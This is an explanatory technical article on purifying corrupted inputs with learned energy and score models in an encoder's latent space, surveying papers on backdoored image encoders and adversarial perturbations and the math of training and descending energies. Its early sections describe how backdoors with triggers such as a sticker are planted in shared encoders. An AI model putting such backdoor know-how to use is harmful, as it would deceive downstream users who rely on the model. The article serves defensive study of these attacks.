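# Purifying corrupted model inputs by descending a learned energy in latent space

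## What is input purification, and what does an energy add to it?

Input purification defends a machine-learning model against malicious inputs without changing the model. The defender alters a suspicious input, or the numbers the model computes from it, until the model produces the output it would give for the clean version. *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) describes the older form, in which a separate model cleans each picture before it reaches the image classifier. Later methods clean an intermediate result inside the classifier. Many methods of both kinds use an energy, a learned function that has low values on typical data and high values on odd data, and clean the data by changing it to lower its energy.

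### A stop sign with a sticker

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (2017), one of the first papers on hidden behaviour planted in neural networks. The researchers trained a traffic-sign detector to read stop signs with a small added mark as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On unmarked pictures it did about as well as a network trained on clean data, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary data would not have noticed the hidden behaviour.

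Image systems now often work in two steps. An encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, typically several hundred, and a small classifier predicts the label from that list. The list is called the picture's latent representation, or latent. A good encoder gives similar latents to similar pictures, so stop signs form one cluster and speed-limit signs another. An attacker can tamper with the encoder so that it still places a plain stop sign among the stop signs but places the same sign with a yellow sticker among the speed-limit signs. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker controls how the encoder is trained and then releases it for others to use.

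Many people would use a backdoored encoder that someone else had published. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants built on third-party weights. Developers also tend to keep such an encoder frozen, building on it without retraining it. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) points out that a backdoor in CLIP, a popular encoder for images and text, then spreads to every search tool or classifier that depends on it. The trigger can also be subtler than a sticker. Some attacks blend a faint second picture into the whole image, and others warp the image slightly.

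### Two threats that look alike from outside

An attacker can also make a model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign without tampering with the encoder. The attacker computes a change to the pixels, usually too faint for a person to see, that causes an intact model to make an error. This change is called an adversarial perturbation. In the best-known case, a classifier mislabels a perturbed photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

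The two cases differ in what the defender can trust. Under an adversarial perturbation, the encoder is sound and only the input has changed, so the encoder will return a good latent if the defender can get the picture close enough to the original. A backdoored encoder is built to return a bad latent whenever enough of the trigger remains in the picture. That latent may be an ordinary one for a speed-limit sign, in which case the defender can't tell from the latent alone that the picture showed a stop sign.

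The threats also differ in timing. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences, separates attacks that happen while the model is in use from backdoors, which enter during training and stay for the life of the model. Once the sticker backdoor is planted, the attacker has no further computing to do, and anyone can trigger it with a yellow sticky note.

### Energy, score and the basic step

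Write $z$ for a latent. An energy $E$ assigns one number to every possible $z$, and that number fixes how probable the latent is:

$$p(z)=\frac{\exp(-E(z))}{Z},\qquad Z=\int \exp(-E(z))\,dz.$$

The exponential turns low energy into high probability density. If one latent's energy is 3 units below another's, its density is about 20 ($e^3$) times as high. The constant $Z$ scales the densities so that the total probability is one. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes that adding the same amount to every energy leaves the density unchanged, so only differences in energy matter.

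Computing $Z$ is hopeless in practice. The integral runs over the whole latent space, and for a latent of 768 numbers even a coarse grid with ten values per number has $10^{768}$ points. Purification gets by without it. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(z) = -E(z) - \log Z,$$

and $Z$ is the same number wherever $z$ happens to be. Its gradient with respect to $z$ is therefore zero, which leaves

$$\nabla_z \log p(z) = -\nabla_z E(z).$$

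This vector, called the score, has one component for each number in the latent and points in the direction where the density rises fastest. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) compares it to the local downhill direction for a ball rolling into a valley.

The basic purification step follows that direction for a short distance:

$$z' = z - \eta\,\nabla_z E(z).$$

The method finds the direction in which the latent's energy rises fastest, moves the latent a small distance the opposite way, and repeats from the new position. The step size $\eta$ sets how far each move goes. A common variant, Langevin dynamics, also adds random noise to each step.

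The descent can be solved by hand for a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points. *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) works out the Gaussian's score and finds that it points back toward the mean. For a round cloud of unit spread centred on $\mu$, the energy is $\tfrac12\|z-\mu\|^2$ and its gradient is $z-\mu$. With $\eta=0.1$, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the centre, so about 35% of the original distance is left after ten steps. If the descent continues indefinitely, every latent converges to $\mu$, whatever picture it came from, and the content is erased along with the corruption. A realistic energy has many valleys instead of one, but removing corruption still risks removing content.

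Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, repair latents without an energy. They estimate the average shift $b$ that a trigger causes in latents and subtract it: $z' = z - \alpha b$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Descending an energy uses almost the same formula, with the gradient $\nabla E(z)$ in place of $b$. The gradient varies with $z$ and a defender can learn it from clean data alone, whereas $b$ is a fixed direction that must be estimated from examples of poisoned inputs or knowledge of the trigger. In principle, an energy can therefore repair damage from an attack that the defender has never seen.

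A plain energy measures only how typical a latent is, so it can miss a corrupted latent that looks typical. If the latent for the stickered stop sign sits at the bottom of the energy valley for speed-limit signs, the slope there is close to zero and the basic step barely moves it. Chen and colleagues address this with a conditional energy, which measures how well the latent fits the outputs of other, trusted encoders for the same picture. This energy can be high even for a latent that would look normal by itself.

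### Reading the height and following the slope

An energy supports two defences. Detection computes $E(z)$ and flags the input if the value exceeds a threshold. Purification moves $z$ downhill on the energy to a repaired latent, which the classifier then uses. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, similarly divides defences that act while a model is in use into those that reject a poisoned input and those that recover the right answer.

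Rejecting a corrupted input is enough for a photo-tagging service, which can skip a picture, but it is much less useful in a car. Ahlers and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign with stickers on it. The car cannot ignore the sign, so the system has to work out what it says.

Good detection and good purification do not always go together. Chen and colleagues train a separate network for each task and report both results for five kinds of adversarial perturbation. On one of the five, the detector scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of attacked from clean inputs. The purifier still restored the correct label for 75.0% of the attacked images, its best result of the five. Plausibly, this attack moves latents too little to raise their energy noticeably, but the slope at the displaced point still leads back. The experiment does not isolate the cause.

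Detection can help purification by limiting how often it runs. *BadActs* (2024), a defence for language models, flags suspicious inputs and repairs only those. Without the detector, it repaired every input, and the model's accuracy on clean inputs fell to the lowest level in the paper's tests. A stricter detector catches more poisoned inputs but also sends more clean ones to repair.

### Repairing the input or repairing the model

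Some papers also use "purify" to mean changing a model's weights rather than its inputs. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who fine-tunes an adapter, the small module that connects an image encoder to a language model. The defender subtracts the public, pretrained weights from the suspect ones to find what the fine-tuning changed, then trains for a few steps on clean samples to estimate what a benign change would look like. Most of the main directions of the two changes lie within 30 degrees of each other, but one direction in the suspect change is more than 70 degrees from any in the benign one. Removing that direction from the weights reduces the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

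After that the model runs at its normal speed, and the backdoor is largely gone. Purification at test time, by contrast, adds work to every query and leaves the backdoor in the weights, where it will become active again if anyone switches the defence off. Yang and colleagues make this point about test-time defences in general. For a defender who has the weights, a trustworthy earlier copy and some clean data, repairing the model looks like the better first choice.

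Many defenders have none of these, or cannot change the model because someone else runs it. They can still use a defence that needs only the encoder's output. Weight repair has also had mixed results. Dunnett and colleagues tested sixteen such methods against eight attacks in more than 122,000 experiments, and found that most of the newer methods did not substantially improve on two early ones. Their benchmark predates Yang and colleagues' method, so it does not show how the best current repairs compare.

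### Three ways to score the result

Suppose the classifier labels the stickered stop sign after the defence has processed it. The purification has worked if the label is "stop", and the attack has succeeded if it is "speed limit". The label may also be "yield", which is still wrong even though the attacker did not ask for it.

Researchers use three measures to keep these outcomes apart:

- **Attack success rate** is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label.
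- **Poisoned accuracy** is the share of triggered or attacked inputs that receive their true label after purification. Some papers, Wu and colleagues among them, call it robust accuracy.
- **Clean accuracy** is accuracy on uncorrupted inputs with the defence switched on.

An answer of "yield" counts toward neither of the first two measures. They can therefore add up to less than 100%, and the shortfall is the share of triggered inputs that received neither the attacker's label nor the correct one. Clean accuracy is also needed because a defence that answered "stop" to every picture would score perfectly on the first two measures for stickered stop signs, yet misclassify every other sign.

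Experiments by Chen and colleagues show that a defence can greatly reduce attack success without restoring poisoned accuracy. Their results are averages over seven backdoor attacks on an encoder for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 99.18% of the time and poisoned accuracy was 0.60%. DeDe, an earlier defence that they ran for comparison, cut attack success to 33.82%, but poisoned accuracy also fell, to 0.36%. Almost two-thirds of the triggered images had moved from the attacker's class to another wrong class, and clean accuracy was down to 29.56%.

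Their own method reached a poisoned accuracy of 66.49% with attack success at 3.43%, so about 30% of triggered images were assigned to neither the correct class nor the attacker's target. The system also mislabels more than a fifth of clean images, with a clean accuracy of 77.47%. The fair target for poisoned accuracy is therefore about 77%, and the method falls some 11 points short of it. Wu and colleagues compared four datasets with between 10 and 200 classes and found that the shortfall grew with the number of classes, as one would expect if a larger choice of labels makes the right one harder to recover.

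In an untargeted attack, the attacker succeeds with any mistake, including "yield". Poisoned accuracy and attack success therefore add up to 100%, so each gives the same information. In the adversarial tests of Chen and colleagues, they averaged 63.68% and 36.32%.

Many papers on defences don't report clean accuracy, so readers cannot tell how much ordinary performance a defence sacrifices to achieve a low attack success rate. Abad and colleagues found that attack success rate was reported for about 65% of defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences, while clean accuracy was reported for only about 48% and 39%, respectively.

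## How is an energy or score learned from clean data?

To learn an energy for latents, a defender runs clean pictures through the encoder and saves the resulting latents. This works even if the encoder is backdoored, because it still behaves normally on pictures without the trigger. The defender then trains a second network, with weights $\theta$, that takes a latent $z$ and outputs its energy, a single number $E_\theta(z)$. The pictures need no labels. Most of the research below used pixels instead of latents, but the losses are the same.

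Training must lower the energy of clean latents while keeping it higher everywhere else. If it only lowered the energy of clean latents, the network could give every latent a very low energy, which would not separate typical latents from odd ones. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (Song and Kingma, 2021) describes three main ways to prevent this: maximum likelihood, noise-contrastive estimation and score matching.

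### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood looks for the weights that make the clean data most probable. Since $-\log p_\theta(z) = E_\theta(z) + \log Z_\theta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{data}}\big[E_\theta(z)\big]+\log Z_\theta .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Reducing the first term lowers the energy of the data. The second term penalises low energy anywhere, because $Z_\theta$ adds up $\exp(-E_\theta)$ over the whole space. Purification could ignore $Z$, but training cannot, because $Z$ changes whenever the weights do. Its gradient with respect to the weights, however, has a convenient form:

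$$\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta=\frac{1}{Z_\theta}\int e^{-E_\theta(z)}\big(-\nabla_\theta E_\theta(z)\big)\,dz=-\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(z)\big].$$

The factor $e^{-E_\theta(z)}/Z_\theta$ is the model's own probability density, so the integral is an average over samples from the model. The full gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML}}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(z)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(z)\big].$$

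Each training step lowers the energy at clean latents and raises it at latents drawn from the model. If the model gives a region too much probability, more samples than clean latents land there, so training raises the region's energy. Once samples and data have the same distribution, the two effects cancel.

A one-parameter energy, $E_\theta(z)=\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, shows how training works. Suppose the data have mean 2 and $\theta$ starts at 0. The gradient $\nabla_\theta E_\theta=\theta-z$ then averages $-2$ over the data and 0 over the model's samples, which have mean $\theta$. The loss gradient is the first average minus the second, or $-2$, so a descent step increases $\theta$ and moves the energy's minimum toward the data.

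The samples are the expensive part. No formula produces them when the energy is a neural network, so training runs a chain of Langevin steps:

$$z_{k+1}=z_k-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla_z E_\theta(z_k)+\epsilon\,\xi_k,\qquad \xi_k\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The chain gives exact samples only in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely small steps, and every change to the weights requires new samples. A common shortcut, contrastive divergence, starts each chain at a data point and stops after a few steps. Song and Kingma warn that these truncated chains bias the gradient and can produce an energy that does not fit the data.

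Flaws in a learned energy may appear only in long sampling runs. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) found that, unless researchers tune the sampling carefully, training tends toward energies whose chains have not converged. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, report that short chains on such an energy give realistic pictures, while long chains give oversaturated ones. The energy is lowest at pictures that look wrong, so a long purification run damages clean inputs. To fix this, they trained in two phases, first with Adam, a fast optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and then with plain gradient descent at a low learning rate. Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *EBM Life Cycle*, later showed that a defence can work without energies that stay stable in very long chains. Their energies kept pictures realistic for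 about 2,000 steps, long enough to purify, although much longer chains still ended in defective pictures.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Noise-contrastive estimation avoids the chain by turning the problem into classification. The defender draws substitute latents from a distribution whose density $p_n$ is known, such as a Gaussian, and trains a classifier to tell them from real ones. With $M$ substitutes for every real latent, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a latent at $z$ is real:

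$$P(\text{real}\mid z)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(z)}{p_{\text{data}}(z)+M\,p_n(z)}.$$

The classifier uses the energy model in place of the unknown $p_{\text{data}}$. Its log-odds that $z$ is real are then

$$h_\theta(z)=-E_\theta(z)-\log Z-\log\big(M\,p_n(z)\big),$$

where $\log Z$ is simply one more number to learn. The loss is the usual one for a two-way classifier, with $\mathrm{sig}(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$:

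$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{data}}\big[\log \mathrm{sig}(h_\theta(z))\big]-M\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_n}\big[\log\big(1-\mathrm{sig}(h_\theta(z))\big)\big].$$

Suppose $M=1$ and real latents are four times as dense as substitutes at some point. The best classifier assigns a probability of 80% to "real" there. The defender can therefore recover the density ratio of four from that probability and multiply it by the known density of the substitutes to get the density of the real latents. Song and Kingma show that at the optimum the model's density equals that of the data and $Z$ has the correct value.

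The substitutes are hard to choose. If they look nothing like real latents, the classifier can separate them by crude features, and the energy captures little fine detail. According to Song and Kingma, the method works best when the substitutes are close to the data but not identical to it. This is hard to arrange when a latent has hundreds of components. Song and Ermon (2019) say in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* that the method typically works well only for low-dimensional data.

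### Denoising score matching

Purification uses only the slope of the energy, so a defender can also train a network to learn the slope directly. Score matching fits a network $s_\theta(z)$ to the true score by minimising the squared difference between them. The true score is unknown, but Aapo Hyvärinen showed in 2005 how to rewrite the loss without it. The rewritten loss contains second derivatives of the energy, and the computation needed to calculate them in full grows with the square of the number of dimensions.

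In 2011 Pascal Vincent found a cheaper way, denoising score matching:

1. Take a clean latent $z$.
2. Draw Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ and form a noisy latent $\tilde z=z+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\sigma$ sets the noise level.
3. Give $\tilde z$ to a denoiser $D_\theta$ and penalise the squared distance between its output and $z$.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DSM}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z,\varepsilon}\Big[\big\|D_\theta(z+\sigma\varepsilon)-z\big\|^2\Big].$$

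Many clean latents could have produced the same noisy one, so the denoiser cannot always recover the original. Squared error is smallest when the denoiser returns the average of these clean latents, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy latent, which is $D^*(\tilde z)=\mathbb{E}[z\mid\tilde z]$.

A result known as Tweedie's identity connects this average to the score. The density of noisy latents adds up the contributions of all clean ones:

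$$p_\sigma(\tilde z)=\int \mathcal N(\tilde z;z,\sigma^2 I)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to $\tilde z$ multiplies it by $(z-\tilde z)/\sigma^2$, so

$$\nabla p_\sigma(\tilde z)=\int\frac{z-\tilde z}{\sigma^2}\,\mathcal N(\tilde z;z,\sigma^2 I)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

Now divide both sides by $p_\sigma(\tilde z)$. The left side becomes $\nabla\log p_\sigma(\tilde z)$. On the right, Bayes' rule says that $\mathcal N(\tilde z;z,\sigma^2 I)\,p(z)/p_\sigma(\tilde z)$ is the probability density of $z$ given $\tilde z$, so the integral is an average over the clean latents that could lie behind the noisy one:

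$$\nabla\log p_\sigma(\tilde z)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z\mid\tilde z]-\tilde z}{\sigma^2}=\frac{D^*(\tilde z)-\tilde z}{\sigma^2}.$$

The score is the denoised point minus the noisy point, divided by $\sigma^2$. A network trained only to remove noise therefore gives the direction in which density rises fastest, without a sampling chain or second derivatives. *Energy-based models for inverse imaging problems* (2025) expresses the same fact using an energy, which is trained so that its gradient, suitably scaled, is the best one-step denoising correction.

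### A worked example

Let the clean data be single numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, let $\sigma=1$, and suppose the noisy point is 3. By Bayes' rule, the density of the clean point $z$ is proportional to

$$e^{-z^2/2}\,e^{-(3-z)^2/2}=e^{-(z-1.5)^2-2.25}.$$

Given a noisy value of 3, the clean value has a Gaussian distribution centred on 1.5, so the best denoiser returns 1.5. The centre is halfway between zero and 3 because the data and the noise have equal spread. Tweedie's identity then gives a score of $(1.5-3)/1^2=-1.5$.

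The second way computes the score from the density of the noisy points, without the denoiser. Variances of independent quantities add, so the noisy points follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. Their log-density is $-\tilde z^2/4$ plus a constant, and its derivative is $-\tilde z/2$, which at $\tilde z=3$ is again $-1.5$.

Chen and colleagues build this Gaussian answer into their denoiser. They rescale every component of the latent to the same standard deviation, then multiply the noisy latent by $\sigma_{\text{data}}^2/(\sigma^2+\sigma_{\text{data}}^2)$, which is one half when $\sigma$ and $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ are both 1. The network only has to learn the correction to this estimate.

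The example also shows a catch. The clean data have a score of $-3$ at the point 3, and the denoiser gave $-1.5$, because it learns the score of the noisy data. How far apart the two are depends on the noise level:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Denoiser's output at 3 | Score at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.97 | −2.97 |
| 1 | 1.50 | −1.50 |
| 10 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

### Why training uses several noise levels

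Small noise makes training difficult, even though it nearly recovers the clean score and so looks best in the table. The network's score target for each training example is $-\varepsilon/\sigma$, and Song and Kingma point out that the variance of this target grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks.

Small noise also leaves most of the latent space out of training. In a latent of 768 numbers, noise of level $\sigma$ moves the latent by about $\sqrt{768}\,\sigma$, or $28\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.01$ that distance is 0.28, and training includes almost nothing farther from the clean data. Large noise covers more of the space but blurs the data, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* describes as shrinkage toward the mean. At $\sigma=10$ the denoiser in the table returns nearly zero, and in a real latent space a denoiser at that noise level would pull stop signs and speed-limit signs toward the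 same average.

Song and Ermon's solution was to train one network on all levels together, with $\sigma$ as an additional input. Their loss is a weighted average over $K$ levels,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sigma_i^2\;\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|s_\theta(\tilde z,\sigma_i)-\frac{z-\tilde z}{\sigma_i^2}\right\|^2\right].$$

They observed that the length of a well-trained score is roughly proportional to $1/\sigma$, so the weight $\sigma_i^2$ stops the smallest noise levels from dominating. For pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1, they used ten noise levels, from 1 down to 0.01. To generate a picture, they started from random pixels, followed the score for the largest noise level, and worked down to the smallest. A network trained only at 0.01 failed to produce reasonable pictures. Without noise, a related form of score matching did not train properly, and its loss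 fluctuated irregularly. Real pictures occupy only a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values, and the score is undefined off that sheet until noise spreads the data beyond it.

A learned score is most reliable where training data are plentiful. Song and Ermon showed this with two round clusters in a plane, centred at $(-5,-5)$ and $(5,5)$. Without added noise, the learned score matched the true one only close to the two centres. Hardly any training points fell elsewhere, so large errors there barely affected the loss. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) warn in *PurSAMERE* that an inaccurate score can be zero at a point where the density has no peak, and a purification method that follows the score will stop there.

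Training with several noise levels reduces this problem, but a trigger can still move a latent to a place that training did not cover. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions, so at $\sigma=1$ it moves a 768-dimensional latent by about 28 in total but only about 1 along any particular direction. This noise would practically never shift a latent by 28 along one direction, as a trigger can. A low denoising loss is therefore weak evidence that the score is accurate for latents that an attack has shifted.

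### Why an accurate energy may have a poor gradient

The first energy-based purifiers were trained by maximum likelihood. Yoon and colleagues argued for denoising instead, because purification uses only the energy's gradient. They observed that maximum likelihood fits the energy itself, and that unless training is perfect, an accurate energy can have an inaccurate gradient. Denoising trains the model to return a disturbed input to its clean state, which is also the purifier's task.

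A learned energy can be accurate in value but have a very inaccurate slope. Suppose we add $0.01\sin(1000z)$ to a correct energy. The energy is now wrong by at most 0.01, too little to affect a detector, but its slope is wrong by as much as 10. The true slope in the worked example was 1.5, so the purifier would often move in the wrong direction.

Yoon and colleagues offered the argument as a conjecture, which their experiments partly support. They compared purifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against an attacker who ignores the purifier and attacks only the classifier. The maximum-likelihood energy of Hill and colleagues reached 78.91% accuracy on attacked images with 1,500 Langevin steps. The denoising-trained model reached 80.24%, and its clean accuracy was about two points higher. The older energy's gradient was evidently good enough to give nearly the same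 accuracy under attack. The clearer gain was speed, since Yoon and colleagues needed orders of magnitude fewer steps. Their method also adds noise to the input first and averages ten runs, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the training loss. In a closer comparison, they removed the random noise from the updates for both kinds of model. This made purification slightly faster with the maximum-likelihood energy and worked much better with the denoising-trained one.

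*Landscape-Awareness for Geometric View Diffusion Model* (2026) reports a similar preference outside security. Training a network to output the score directly was more efficient and more stable than training one to output an energy and then differentiating it.

But the two kinds of training differ less sharply than the argument implies. Maximum likelihood uses the gradient because the sampling chain follows it, and a bad gradient produces bad samples that later training steps correct. Song and Kingma describe a limiting case in which each chain starts at a data point and takes a single, very small Langevin step. The training gradient then becomes that of score matching, up to a scale factor. Denoising therefore seems to be a more direct way to learn a good gradient, and one that takes much less computation, but not the only way.

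### Which routes give a detector, a purifier or both

A detector needs the energy's height and a purifier its slope, and not every route supplies both.

| Training route | Usable as a detector? | Usable as a purifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Yes, if the sampling chains converge | Yes, but slowly |
| Noise-contrastive estimation | Yes | Doubtful, and not when the substitutes' density is unknown |
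| Denoising, network outputs a score | Indirectly, by the length of the score | Yes |
| Denoising, network outputs an energy | Yes, though heights in separate clusters may not be comparable | Yes |

Chen and colleagues use noise-contrastive estimation for detection. They state that it cannot supply the score that purification needs, so they also train a denoiser. Their substitutes are real latents paired with the trusted encoders' outputs for other pictures. Because the density of these substitutes is unknown and can't be corrected for, the network learns only the ratio of the clean density to the substitutes' density. The slope of the log-ratio is the clean score minus the substitutes' score. If both were Gaussian with mean 0, and the clean data had variance 1 and the substitutes variance 4, the slope at the point 3 would be $-2.25$ instead of the clean score of $-3$. In regions where the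 two distributions match, the slope would be zero.

A network that outputs only a score gives no energy value to compare with a threshold. Yoon and colleagues used the norm of the score instead, and found that its distribution differed between attacked and natural images. By Tweedie's identity, this norm is the size of the denoiser's correction divided by $\sigma^2$, so the test flags inputs that the denoiser would change a lot. Like a threshold on the energy, it will miss a corrupted latent at the wrong local minimum.

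Denoising can also train a network that outputs an energy. The negative gradient of the energy is used as the score, so one network provides both. Each training step takes more compute because it differentiates a gradient, which is why Song and Ermon chose a network that outputs the score directly.

Such an energy can also be a poor detector because its gradient doesn't capture how much of the data each cluster holds. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the clean data are stop signs with density $p_0$, and the rest lie in a distant cluster. Near the stop signs, $\log p(z)=\log\pi+\log p_0(z)$, and the constant $\log\pi$ vanishes from the gradient. An energy can therefore match the score perfectly within both clusters while assigning too much energy to every stop sign, and a single threshold would then flag too many clean ones. *Energy Discrepancies* (2023) calls score-based methods "nearsighted" for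 this reason. Large noise levels help because they join the clusters. The purifier is unaffected because the gradients within each cluster are correct.

*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) trains an energy whose absolute values are meaningful, as well as its slopes. The energy is trained to match two slopes, one as the noisy point moves and one as the noise level changes. When the noise is very large, the noisy points follow an almost pure Gaussian, whose density is known exactly. This fixes the energy's value at high noise, and the second slope then determines its value at low noise, where the data are nearly clean. The resulting density is normalized, and training on both slopes also improved the model as a denoiser.

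## How does a corrupted input move down the energy, and when should it stop?

Gradient descent with step size 0.1 on the energy $E(z)=\tfrac12 z^2$, the one-dimensional case of the earlier Gaussian example, moves a latent from 3 to about 1.05 after ten steps, 0.13 after thirty, and 0 in the limit. If an attack had moved this latent from 1 to 3, ten steps would repair it almost perfectly. But they would also move an untouched latent from 3 to 1.05, and another from 1 to 0.35. The stopping time determines how much of the input survives, and descent on this energy shrinks content and corruption at the same rate.

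Purification therefore needs an energy that is steeper in the directions of corruption than in the directions that carry content. Suppose the latent has a second component $c$ that encodes the kind of traffic sign, and the energy is $\tfrac12 z^2+\tfrac{1}{200}c^2$. If both components start at 3, thirty steps reduce the corrupted $z$ to 0.13 and leave $c$ at 2.91. After 1,000 steps, $c$ falls to 1.10. A defender who stops between 30 and 100 steps removes nearly all the corruption and loses less than a tenth of the content. With a learned energy, nobody knows in advance which range of steps will work, or whether any will.

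### Three ways to move

Plain descent is deterministic, so the same starting latent always ends in the same place. A Langevin purifier uses the same noisy update as the sampling chains in maximum-likelihood training. On $E=\tfrac12z^2$, with $\epsilon^2/2=0.1$ so that the downhill part of each step is unchanged, the average over many runs still reaches 1.05 after ten steps, but single runs scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 0.96. After a long run, the latent ends up at a random point from a distribution centred on 0, and the content is lost, as it is with plain descent. The noise can help a latent escape a shallow dip where plain descent would get stuck, but it also means that the same picture may get different labels on different runs.

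A purifier can also add all its noise at the start and then remove it with a denoiser. With the Gaussian denoiser from the earlier worked example, a latent at 3 ends up, on average, at 2.4 if $\sigma=0.5$ and at 0.3 if $\sigma=3$. The noise level therefore controls how far the latent moves, as the stopping time does when descending the energy.

### Long Langevin chains

Early energy-based purifiers worked on images rather than latents, so $x$ below stands for pixel values. They used Langevin dynamics and, according to Yoon and colleagues, typically needed more than 1,000 steps.

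Hill and colleagues explained why such long chains could work. Each step of a Langevin chain depends only on its current position, so the chain eventually loses any trace of the adversarial perturbation. It would eventually lose the picture's class too, but much more slowly, because the energy has deep valleys and the chain rarely leaves the one it is in. A picture of a horse still shows a horse after thousands of steps, long after the perturbation has disappeared.

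Their CIFAR-10 results show both effects. Against an attacker unaware of the purifier, ten steps gave 95.86% clean accuracy and 0.01% poisoned accuracy. With 1,500 steps, poisoned accuracy rose to the 78.91% reported earlier, but clean accuracy fell to 84.12%. Against an informed attacker, chains of up to 100 steps gave almost no protection, and the benefit levelled off at around 2,000 steps.

More steps do not make up for a poor energy. In the same comparison, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 1,500 raised the poisoned accuracy of JEM, an earlier network that serves as both classifier and energy model, from 12.55% to 23.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 90.93% to 75.5%.

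In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill and colleagues built the stopping time into the training. They kept a store of sample pictures and updated them in rounds of about 100 Langevin steps. After each round, every picture had a 5% chance of being replaced with a fresh, realistic one, so a picture went through 2,000 steps on average before replacement. They put the useful range for defence at roughly 1,000 to 3,000 steps, compared with 20 to 200 for generating pictures. On ImageNet, however, they used only 200 steps, against perturbations a quarter as large as those on CIFAR-10.

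Long chains take a lot of computation, and because they are random, the classifier's output has to be averaged over many of them. When Hill and colleagues averaged over about ten chains, the predicted label still varied for some pictures. It became consistent at about 150 chains. At 1,500 steps per chain, 150 chains require 225,000 gradient computations for one small photograph.

### A few steps after added noise

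Yoon and colleagues called their faster method Adaptive Denoising Purification. It combines noise at the start with deterministic steps along the learned score $s(x)$:

1. Add Gaussian noise of level $\sigma$ to the picture.
2. Compute the score, take a tiny trial step $x^{+}=x+\delta\,s(x)$ with $\delta=10^{-5}$, and compute the score again there.
3. Use the two scores to set the step size $\alpha$.
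4. Move to $x+\alpha\,s(x)$ and go back to the trial step, until the stopping rule applies.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with new noise, ten times in all, and average the classifier's outputs.

The step size is

$$\alpha=\lambda\,\delta\left(1-\frac{s(x)^{\top}s(x^{+})}{\|s(x)\|^2}\right)^{-1},\qquad \lambda=0.05.$$

The bracket measures how much the score shrinks over the trial step, and so how narrow the valley is. On $E=\tfrac12z^2$ it equals $\delta$, which gives $\alpha=0.05$, and the step covers 5% of the distance to the bottom. In a valley with energy $\tfrac1{200}z^2$, the score shrinks a hundred times more slowly, $\alpha$ is 5, and the step again covers 5% of the distance. The defender doesn't have to tune the step size by hand, but has to compute the score twice per step. The adaptive steps did not work well without the added noise, so Yoon and colleagues went back to a hand-tuned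 schedule.

Their paper gives two versions of the stopping rule. In the main text, the run ends when the step size $\alpha$ falls below a threshold, and in the pseudocode, it ends when the length of the score does. The threshold is 0.001, and the number of steps is also limited. On $E=\tfrac12z^2$, $\alpha$ stays at 0.05, so the rule in the text would never end the run. The rule in the pseudocode would end it after 157 steps, by which time a latent that started at 3 has shrunk to less than 0.001. Under either rule, only the limit on the number of steps would preserve any content. Descending a learned energy with many small valleys removes less content, because a picture can reach the bottom of a nearby valley and still look like itself.

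Against attackers unaware of the purifier, the classifier alone scored 95.80% clean and 0% poisoned accuracy on CIFAR-10. Purifying with a noise level of 0.1 gave 93.09% and 85.45%, while a noise level of 0.25 gave 86.14% and 80.24%. Although the smaller noise level was better on both measures, Yoon and colleagues used 0.25 as their standard setting. They took that value from a rule of thumb based on the typical distance between two pictures, and it was also the best level against attackers who knew about the purifier.

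A wider sweep in the same paper covers both extremes. Its poisoned accuracies are a few points higher than those in the main results at the same noise level.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy, unaware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.35% | 66.94% |
| 0.10 | 93.09% | 87.13% |
| 0.25 | 86.14% | 83.93% |
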